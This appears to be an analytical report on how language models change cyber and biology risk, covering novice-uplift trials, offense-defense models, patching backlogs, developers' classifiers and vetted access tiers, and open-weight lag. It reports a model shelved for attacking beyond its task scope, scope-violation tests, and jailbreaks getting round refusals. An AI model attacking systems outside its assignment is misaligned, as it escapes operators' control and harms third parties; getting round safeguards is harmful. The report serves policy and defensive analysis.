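This doesn't make the ability less dangerous, because an exploit works equally well however the model learned to write it. But developers could put similar effort into other fields where a computer can check the answers, so cybersecurity's lead may not last. And if good exercises matter more than the size of the model, competitors can copy the ability sooner. GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at writing Chrome exploits, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

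Another objection is that language models only seem more consequential in cybersecurity because their abilities there are easier to measure. A laboratory can run a hacking benchmark overnight, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues needed nearly 7,000 people to measure persuasion. The field with the most tests will tend to have the most impressive results to announce. Cybersecurity tests also favour tasks that a computer can score. For example, the AI Security Institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a modest computing budget, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. It added that this estimate holds only for tasks like those in its "narrow cyber suite".

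Models' cybersecurity skills are easier to measure than their skills in other fields. This probably exaggerates the contrast between fields, but it can't explain the new flaws Mozilla confirmed in Firefox. The ease of measurement is a better reason to doubt general statements about "cyber ability". Models are much better at network attacks than at avoiding detection, so an average over the whole field hides the weakness that matters most against an alert defender.

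### What happened when people tried it?

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by giving it to some, withholding it from others and comparing the results. Biology and hacking each have one such trial, and the two are fairly similar in size. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of people working in a real laboratory. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking trial that the AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND.

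| | Biology trial | Hacking trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 157 people, from novices to people with technical skills |
| Dates | June to August 2025 | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| Comparison | Internet with or without models | With or without AI tools |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Half of those with AI met refusals |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | Mostly no significant gain in completing an attack |

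The biology participants had eight weeks to learn, without instruction, the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and had to work out which reagents they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling loops of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without.

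With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were hints of a benefit. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis of all the tasks together suggests that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with no benefit or a fairly large one, but it makes a tenfold gain very unlikely.

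The hacking trial gives a similar impression. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical skills. Most of the novices' gain came on the early questions, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills or the motivation to keep going. The models' refusals slowed people down, so the result is a poor estimate of what someone could do with a fully jailbroken model.

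These two trials don't show that models in 2025 added more to hacking than to biology. They used different tasks and definitions of success, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The best evidence of a difference comes from RAND's subsequent work.

In 2025, study participants had eight hours and a chatbot to solve a set of hacking challenges, and almost all of them failed at the harder ones. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people intervened only when a process got stuck.

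The follow-up didn't test new participants, so it doesn't measure how many novices would get this far. Nobody was defending the targets. In one case, a model used progress another model had left on the target, so some of the attacks may look quicker and cheaper than a fresh attempt would be. Still, the change is large. A novice with a chatbot has to understand its advice, type the right commands and notice when something goes wrong. An agent does all of this itself, so the novice's lack of skill matters much less.

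An agent can't do the same for a novice in a laboratory unless it has robotic equipment. Participants in the biology trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. On the digital biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), though, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The physical work therefore seems to be much of the reason models have added less to biology so far, though the studies also differ in other ways.

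This difference may shrink as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials of how much models help people with tasks related to biological and similar weapons. Trials of models from 2024 found no significant gain, but in a later trial, people with Claude Opus 4 performed about 2.5 times as well as people without it. Newer models are more capable, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much they help.

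It isn't clear that novices gain the most from AI in hacking. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. The teams weren't assigned at random, so those that used AI may have differed in other ways. It could also be that novices gain more on tasks an agent can finish alone, since experts could have done those anyway, while experts gain more on tasks where the agent gets stuck and needs skilled help.

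### Persuasion as a tool for attackers

In persuasion, how much an attacker gains from a language model depends on how long the effect has to last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations with the models. Among those who replied, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone trying to swing an election would have to keep reaching the same voters, or reach them shortly before the vote.

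A fraudster needs a victim's trust for only a few minutes. In the last of the experiments, 18 professional fundraisers competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The sums were tiny, the charity was real and the participants had volunteered for a study, so this result may not carry over to scams. But it suggests that a model could help a criminal talk someone into an immediate payment. The same skill could help a hacker persuade an employee to reveal a password, so more persuasive models can also make cyberattacks easier.

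### How developers rate the risks

OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. Its framework also covers biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers similar risks, as well as harmful manipulation.

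The ratings are hard to compare across fields because each field has its own thresholds. A model is Critical in OpenAI's cyber category if it can attack hardened systems in certain ways, regardless of how many people the attacks would harm. A model could therefore have a lower rating in biology than in cybersecurity even if its expected harm is greater in biology.

Anthropic's precautions suggest that it was more worried about biology than about cybersecurity. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). For cybersecurity, it aimed to allow debugging and some searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give an attacker "significant uplift", and that misuse could be catastrophic. These are Anthropic's own assessments, and its announcement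 includes no trial with human participants.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology restrictions. It says this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. It still routes Fable 5 users' questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. How broadly Anthropic blocks a field depends partly on the danger, but also on how well its classifiers can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and probably on how much business it would lose. A ban on most questions about code would make Fable 5 useless to many of its customers.

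### How much harm could an attack do?

The best-known cyberattacks did not involve language models, but they give an idea of how much damage a cyberattack can do. WannaCry and NotPetya were programs that spread from computer to computer in 2017. The US and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. The table compares them with attacks on a power grid and a hospital laboratory supplier, and with COVID-19. COVID-19, whose origin is disputed, is included only to show how much harm a pandemic can do.

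| Event | Deaths | Cost or disruption | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine power grid attack, 2015 | None confirmed | About 225,000 customers lost power | Power back within hours |
| WannaCry, 2017 | None confirmed | £92 million for England's health service alone, by a British government estimate | Mostly days to weeks |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None confirmed | About $10 billion worldwide, by a White House estimate | Days to months |
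| Synnovis laboratories, London, 2024 | One in which the attack played a part | Thousands of postponed appointments and operations | Months |
| COVID-19 | About 15 million by the end of 2021, by a World Health Organization estimate | $13.8 trillion by 2024, by an International Monetary Fund projection | Years |

In the London case, King's College Hospital found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death. Such deaths are easy to miss because a delayed test or ambulance rarely appears as the cause of death. The true death toll of attacks on hospitals is therefore probably higher than the confirmed one, but it would have to be millions of times higher to match that of COVID-19.

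Harm also depends on how likely an attack is. If a model raised the annual chance of another $10 billion attack like NotPetya by ten percentage points, it would add $1 billion a year in expected damage. A pandemic that costs as much as COVID-19 would add the same amount if the model raised its annual probability by only about 1 in 13,800. These figures leave out deaths, which would make the pandemic even worse by comparison.

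Nobody can measure the small change that language models might make to the probability of a human-caused outbreak. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold gain from models, such an outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their estimate is an informed guess about an event with almost no precedents. Cyberattacks happen every day, so there is much better evidence that models can help cause harm in cybersecurity, even though the worst plausible outcome is smaller.

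Cyber damage is also easier to repair than the damage from a disease outbreak. A company with working backups can restore its files, and a software fix costs almost nothing to copy. After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers in ten days. In an outbreak, nobody can recall the virus, and vaccines have to be given to people one at a time.

Some cyberattacks can do damage that is slow or impossible to reverse. A victim can't make stolen medical records secret again, and an attack that destroys large electrical transformers could leave a region waiting months for replacements. Ukraine's engineers restored power quickly after the 2015 cyberattack partly because they could still operate the switches by hand. An attack that disabled power, water and hospitals across a country for weeks could kill many thousands of people, and it could spread faster than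 any disease. Nothing like that has happened yet, so we can't infer much from past attacks about how bad the worst one could be.

The harm from AI research would be indirect. A model that sped up this research might not hurt anyone itself, but it would lead sooner to models that are more capable in every other field, including hacking and biology. If that happened, AI research could be the most consequential of these fields.

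## Do attackers or defenders gain more from the same model?

A model that can find a flaw in Firefox can help either Mozilla or a criminal. The criminal can attack as soon as there is a working exploit, whereas Mozilla has to write a fix and get it onto millions of computers. So far, models have sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. This imbalance does little harm to organisations that install fixes within days, but it could do a lot to those that take months.

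### Is attacking easier than defending?

Slayton (2017) argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that no single answer holds for all of cyberspace, because the value and cost of attack and defence depend on who is attacking whom and why. She compares what an attack is worth to the attacker with what the defence is worth to the defender, after subtracting each side's costs. Many analysts assume that attackers have the advantage online because they need only one way in, while defenders have to guard them all, but Slayton considers this too vague to be useful.

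Her main example is Stuxnet, the malware the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges. She estimates that it cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. The biggest expense was learning how Iran's engineers ran the centrifuges, because much of that knowledge was in people's heads, not on any computer.

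Slayton argues that skilled labour makes up most of the cost of both attack and defence. Language models make some of that labour much cheaper, but defenders also have to keep track of what software they run and decide when to interrupt work for an update. Slayton blames most failures of defence on poor management of this kind. A model that gives both sides the same hacking skill could therefore still help attackers more, because that skill is a larger part of what they need.

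Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* argues that attackers have had a systemwide advantage for decades. It recommends defences that protect many organisations at once, since attackers reuse one attack on many victims. This need not contradict Slayton's view, because she is judging single operations, and a criminal who fails to rob a well-defended bank can still rob many companies with weaker defences.

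### What happens when both sides search harder?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens if attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A at random and defenders find D. The attackers can use only the ones that the defenders missed:

zero-days left for attackers = A × (N − D) / N

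For a program with 100 flaws, the formula gives these averages:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of the flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools for both sides give attackers more flaws to exploit. Once defenders find about half of the flaws, further improvement helps defenders more, because the number of flaws known only to attackers shrinks.

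The result assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as defenders find it. Relaxing the first assumption helps defenders, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe, and two sides searching with the same model probably do find many of the same flaws. The third assumption is badly wrong for software like Log4j, where attackers were still using the flaw years after its discovery.

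### Does fixing flaws make software safer?

Researchers have long disputed whether defenders are anywhere near the halfway point. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla reported that the available data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If people keep finding flaws in a program as fast as ever, their repairs have hardly reduced the number that remain.

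Rescorla also argued, as Garfinkel and Dafoe recount, that attackers were unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders, so fixing a flaw would do little to stop them. This is the case at the top of the table, where defenders who find 2 flaws out of 100 remove only about 2% of those the attackers have. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the most sophisticated study of rediscovery, by the research organisation RAND, supports Rescorla but isn't conclusive.

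Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006), after studying seven and a half years of the OpenBSD operating system. Of the reported flaws, 62% dated from the first version they studied, but people were reporting these older flaws less and less often. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the analysis to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable with age, although today's developers weren't necessarily writing safer code.

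Then in 2026 Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. So a fall in reports may mean only that people have found the flaws their methods can find. Finding those flaws is still useful if attackers have the same methods. But N in the formula is the number of flaws that current tools can find, so it rises whenever a better model comes out.

Some evidence suggests that rediscovery has become common. Of the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in October 2026, 360 (38%) were already known. This figure measures overlap between defenders, and criminals may search different code. Still, if attackers with a similar model would find many of the same flaws, defensive searching hinders them far more than Rescorla expected.

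### A race to find one flaw

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula has no patch delay, and the following illustrative model adds one. Suppose attackers find a given flaw at an average rate of a per year and defenders at a rate of d, and the fix is in place a time T after the defenders find it. (A rate of 0.1 a year means an average wait of ten years.) The defenders find the flaw first with probability d/(a + d). The attackers must then also fail to find it throughout the patch delay, which has probability e^(−aT). This gives:

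chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix is in place = 1 − d/(a + d) × e^(−aT)

The rates in this table are invented.

| Situation | Chance that attackers get there first |
|---|---|
| a = 0.1, d = 0.2, patch delay of three months | 35% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 48% |
| Both search ten times faster, and the patch delay is also ten times shorter | 35% |
| Both search ten times faster, but defenders start doing so six months earlier | 24% |

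In all but the last row, defenders search twice as fast as attackers, so with no patch delay the chance would be 33% whether attackers are slow or fast. A three-month delay adds about two percentage points when attackers are slow and about fifteen when they are fast, because fast attackers can do much more searching in that time.

A six-month head start lowers the chance to 24%, below where it began. A three-month head start would only bring it back to 35%, because defenders would spend all three months waiting for the fix to reach people. On these assumptions, giving defenders a new model first is worthwhile only if they have it for longer than they take to patch. In practice, how long the lead lasts depends on how soon competitors catch up.

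The model leaves out attackers who learn from published fixes. If they can write an exploit on the day a fix appears, as Project Zero now assumes, everyone who installs the fix later is exposed, no matter who found the flaw first. The model also treats the patch delay as constant, but a large increase in reports could lengthen it. If the delay grew from three months to six while both sides searched at the faster rates, the attackers' chance would rise from 48% to 60%.

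In other ways the model is too pessimistic. Attackers count as winning even if they find a flaw the day before the fix arrives, or never write an exploit for it. As far as anyone knows, attackers never exploit most published flaws.

### Other layers of defence

Defenders don't have to win every race, because an unpatched program may sit behind a firewall, a login check and a malware scanner. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how well such layers hold up when AI lets attackers make huge numbers of different attempts. If there are n layers, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability p, and attackers make k attempts, then:

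chance that at least one attempt succeeds = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ

If a system has ten layers of defence that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of breaking in. Each extra layer multiplies that chance by 0.43, so three more layers more than offset a tenfold increase in attempts. Lohn concludes that small improvements in defence can offset enormous growth in the number of attacks.

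This holds only if the layers fail independently, and one stolen administrator password may get an attacker past several of them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* emphasises instead that a network offers many paths and the attacker needs only one. In Lohn's formula, extra paths have roughly the same effect as extra attempts, so more layers can offset them too, but only if every path has those layers, including paths through forgotten servers.

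Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a layer stays broken once they break it, but each attempt risks detection. If there are 15 layers that each take 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through is less than 5%. If the chance of detection falls to 2.5% per attempt, the same formula predicts that about 70 of them succeed. A defence that depends on noticing intruders could therefore fail quite suddenly if models got better at hiding, which is one of their weaker skills so far.

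Detection speed also matters. In Lohn's model, if intruders and defenders both become ten times faster, each intrusion is as likely to succeed as before, though attackers have time for more of them. Small changes in one side's speed relative to the other have a much larger effect. Defenders can also add deliberate delays, such as requiring a person to approve risky actions.

### The backlog of fixes

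The share of model-found flaws with a fix varies widely. Under 1% of Mythos Preview's findings had a fix when Anthropic announced the model, and about 6% of OpenAI's exploitable Linux flaws had one after ten days. Mozilla had fixed about three-quarters of the serious Firefox flaws by the time OpenAI announced them. These figures come from different points in the process, so they don't show how quickly each group works. They also count the fixes developers have written, not the computers that have installed them.

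The workload has grown quickly too, and Linux's security list now gets more than ten times as many reports as it used to. If a team receives 50 reports a week but can handle only 40, it will have a backlog of more than 500 after a year, and each new report will wait longer than the last. SRLabs, a security consultancy, warns that maintainers under this pressure start trying to cut the number of incoming reports instead of the underlying risk. It also finds that experts still have to review almost all of AI's suggestions in its audits.

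Linus Torvalds said in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which suggests that Linux may be catching up. But Linux has thousands of contributors, and a library with one volunteer maintainer may not catch up. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI helps fund Patch the Planet, a project founded with the security company Trail of Bits to support open-source maintainers.

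Models could also write the fixes themselves. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software, including Linux and Chrome. The company, which sells a password manager, generated 6,480 patches and discarded 400 because the model seemed to have looked for the official fix. The rest turned out as follows:

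| Result of the patch | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without harming anything else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

When the models got only correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, the share of clean fixes rose to just 31%. With wrong information, it fell to 15%. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, because they blocked one way of reaching the dangerous code but left that code in place. In one program, both models often neutralised certain characters in the user's input, when the proper fix was to replace the component that ran the input with a restricted one.

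These figures probably understate what models can do with an ordinary flaw. 1Password deliberately chose flaws that needed changes in several places, and critics told the company that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. Newer models have come out since. Tim Jarret of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that automation can easily patch some kinds of flaw, such as those that let an attacker slip commands to a database. He said others can be exploited in several ways and need a person who understands the context.

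Each attempt cost between $2 and $3, and about one in four produced a clean patch, so a clean patch costs roughly $10 to generate. Telling it apart from the three bad ones costs more. Attackers have an advantage here because a computer can check an exploit automatically, while someone accepting a patch has to be confident that it closes every route to the flaw and breaks nothing that customers rely on. Anthropic advised 1Password to test patches by running the software instead of just reading the code, and to keep experts as the final reviewers.

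### Organisations that patch slowly

Organisations still have to install a good patch, and many are slow to do so. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these "trailing-edge organizations", which also have old software and too few security staff. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

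The race model shows why speeding up both sides affects organisations so differently. The figures below keep the same invented search rates and vary only how long an organisation takes to have the fix in place after defenders find the flaw.

| Patch delay | Attackers first, at the old speed | Attackers first, with both sides ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 34% | 36% |
| One year | 40% | 75% |

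At the new speed, an organisation that patches slowly is about twice as likely to be exposed as one that patches quickly. It was only a little worse off at the old speed, which may be why so many organisations could get away with patching late.

Murphy and Stone also think these organisations survived because most weren't worth attacking. Skilled hackers were scarce and chose richer targets. Suppose an attack takes $500 worth of a hacker's time and has a 2% chance of extracting $10,000. It brings in $200 on average, so it loses money. If an agent can do the same work for $20, the attack is profitable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) similarly predicts that attackers will go after small and unusual systems they used to ignore, because a low success rate no longer matters when attempts are cheap. The FortiGate attackers of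 early 2026 fit this prediction, since they used AI to reach many victims and moved on whenever a target was well protected.

A large organisation can be slow too. In March 2017 the credit reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in on May 13 and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed them and shut the application down on July 30. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems. Murphy and Stone think AI could now keep such an inventory and would probably have found the forgotten application. But Equifax already knew it needed an inventory, and an AI tool would have helped only if the company had used it.

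Some systems are very hard to patch. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, owners of industrial controllers and network equipment had to wait for each manufacturer to build and test an update. The updates took weeks, and never came if the manufacturer had gone out of business. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points out that schools, hospitals and utilities often can't afford to replace old systems like these. A newly discovered flaw in such a system helps attackers, while the owner can only disconnect the system or put other protection in front of it.

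Small organisations do benefit indirectly. If Microsoft or Google uses a model to remove flaws before releasing a product, every customer gains, even one with no security staff. OpenAI also lets approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in the services they sell, according to Axios. Just Security predicts that many organisations will move to cloud services that a few large companies protect. This would shorten patch delays, but one mistake at a large provider could then affect all its customers.

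Murphy and Stone doubt that the market will solve the problem quickly. A company that loses its customers' data doesn't bear most of the cost, so it spends less on security than the harm would justify. Companies usually spend more after an attack, but if many are attacked at once, they will all compete for the same small pool of experts. Modernising old systems can then take years.

### Will the flaws run out?

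The optimistic case is that software contains a finite number of flaws and models can find most of them. Defenders can also catch flaws before new code is released, as Google's agent did with the SQLite flaw, so that attackers never get a chance to find them. Murphy and Stone are pessimistic about the next few years but expect this to favour defence in the long run. They add that most of the code in use today is older code, and that the models of 2025 were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code.

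The pessimistic case is that AI will also produce flaws faster. People with little programming experience now use models to write software, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this code is entering companies' systems and open-source projects. In an earlier paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn expects AI to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones. SRLabs adds that often nobody can explain what a piece of AI-written code is meant to do, which makes its mistakes harder to recognise.

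In the long run, the rate at which programmers add flaws matters more than the number already there. Suppose they add 1,000 a year, and each one starts the race described above. At the original search rates, attackers find about 350 of them before the fix is in place. If both sides search ten times faster, attackers find about 480. If AI also leads programmers to add five times as many flaws, attackers find about 2,400 at that faster rate. If checks before release instead remove four out of five of the original 1,000, they find about 96. The same model could lead to either result, depending on whether developers use it mainly to write more code or to check it.

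*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, argues that neither side's advantage is predetermined and that researchers can measure it. One way would be to run a model on a program, have developers fix every flaw it finds, and then run the same model again with the same budget. If the second search finds far fewer flaws, the supply of flaws the model can find is shrinking. The published Firefox results don't provide this test, because GPT-6 Cyber was a new model. They show that Firefox still had flaws to find, but not how many are left.

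Researchers could estimate how many flaws remain from the overlap between two searches. If one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are the same, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. It has therefore probably found about 40% of all the flaws, which makes the total about 200 and leaves about 60 that neither team found. If the two teams use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

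Knowing the age of the flawed code, which Ozment and Schechter recorded for OpenBSD, would also help. If most of the serious flaws that models find next year are decades old, defenders are working through a backlog that should eventually shrink. If most are in code written in the past year, developers are adding flaws about as fast as they remove them, and better searching alone won't fix that.

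## What do restrictions on cyber-capable models achieve, and what do they cost?

The main purpose of restricting a cyber-capable model is to let defenders use it before attackers have anything as good. By the earlier calculation, this helps only if the head start is longer than the patch delay. Most estimates put the head start in 2026 at four to seven months. Much of the burden also fell on defenders, because a safeguard that stops a criminal from writing an exploit usually stops a security tester too.

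### Blocked requests and vetted customers

Developers block some requests by default and lift some of those blocks for customers they have vetted. Anthropic gives detailed examples for each of Fable 5's four request categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
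| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, investigating a break-in, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

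Defenders also use some of the prohibited techniques. For example, testers hide files from antivirus software to see whether it would catch a real attacker. Anthropic still blocks requests for help with them because the techniques can do a lot of harm and are common in real attacks.

The low-risk requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution make up most of its safety margin, which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin can block many more honest requests. As an invented example, suppose 100 of every 100,000 security requests come from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifiers block 95% of the attackers' requests and 4% of everyone else's. With a wide margin, they block 99% and 10%. The wide margin therefore blocks four more malicious requests and 5,994 more honest ones, or about 1,500 honest requests for each malicious one. That may still be worthwhile, since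 a blocked defender often loses only a few minutes and a successful attack can cost millions.

OpenAI relies more on vetting its customers. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general-purpose models without the usual filters, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6 Cyber.

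OpenAI tested how often its models answer advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting round a login check.

| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here because the model itself still refused. OpenAI wrote the test and chose difficult requests, so Blue may still be useful for routine defence despite the 2.0%. But a defender who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable probably needs Red.

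GPT-5.6 Cyber isn't always more skilled than Sol. Cyber did better on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard limits and was better at finding flaws and writing them up. Much of the benefit to a Red customer is therefore that the model complies with requests, and someone who thoroughly jailbroke the public model might get nearly as much.

OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and makes them sign legal declarations. Since September 1 it has also required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. The requirement is sensible because hackers have already run whole campaigns on other people's AI accounts.

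Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April with 11 founding partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and about 40 other organisations, according to Just Security. Anthropic offered them $100 million in credits to use Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It later offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that Glasswing let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the best evidence that restricting Mythos Preview achieved something. However, the figure comes from Anthropic, which ran the scheme, and it counts vulnerabilities found, which far outnumber those fixed and patched everywhere.

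### What a "Critical" rating leads to

OpenAI ties its precautions to its "Critical" threshold. A Critical model can find "previously unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them" in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to the plain-language version of the threshold quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

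The Critical rating has led to quite different release decisions. GPT-6 Astra went to some vetted security customers on September 3, and OpenAI planned to extend it to most paying users soon afterwards. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company was especially cautious because of the Hugging Face incident. The delay annoyed subscribers, and within hours Sam Altman apologised for the "messy rollout". GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, went only to selected Daybreak Red customers in November, though OpenAI plans to offer it to the whole tier.

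On November 17 OpenAI released two Critical models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and gave most paying subscribers access that day. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 50.5% at a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's price. Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI had given vetted customers priority with a weaker Critical model. Now it was selling a stronger one to ordinary subscribers and relying on blocking requests to keep it safe.

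The 6.2 models are more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but their blocks are stricter than before. OpenAI admits that these blocks hinder some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks. In early tests, the new models' rules were easier to get round than GPT-6 Astra's, and OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals in response.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September for a different reason. The company said the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Vetting customers would not solve that problem, because an honest customer's agent could still attack the wrong system.

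OpenAI now tests for this behaviour by putting a vulnerable service within a model's reach but outside its assignment. GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93% of tests without special safety instructions and in 100% with them, according to Help Net Security. This small difference matters when many agents are running. If 1,200 agents without the instructions each came across one such service and behaved independently, the chance of at least one attack would be about 57%.

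### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Restricting a closed model stops giving defenders an advantage once attackers can download an equally capable one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long that takes by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model and counting the months between their releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which gives the lower figure. On simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which gives the higher one. AISI trusts the network result less because there were fewer networks than tasks.

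The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks and similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. The Chinese model was therefore about four months behind in hacking, compared with six months behind overall. The lead in hacking matters most for these restrictions.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. One full attempt at The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt.

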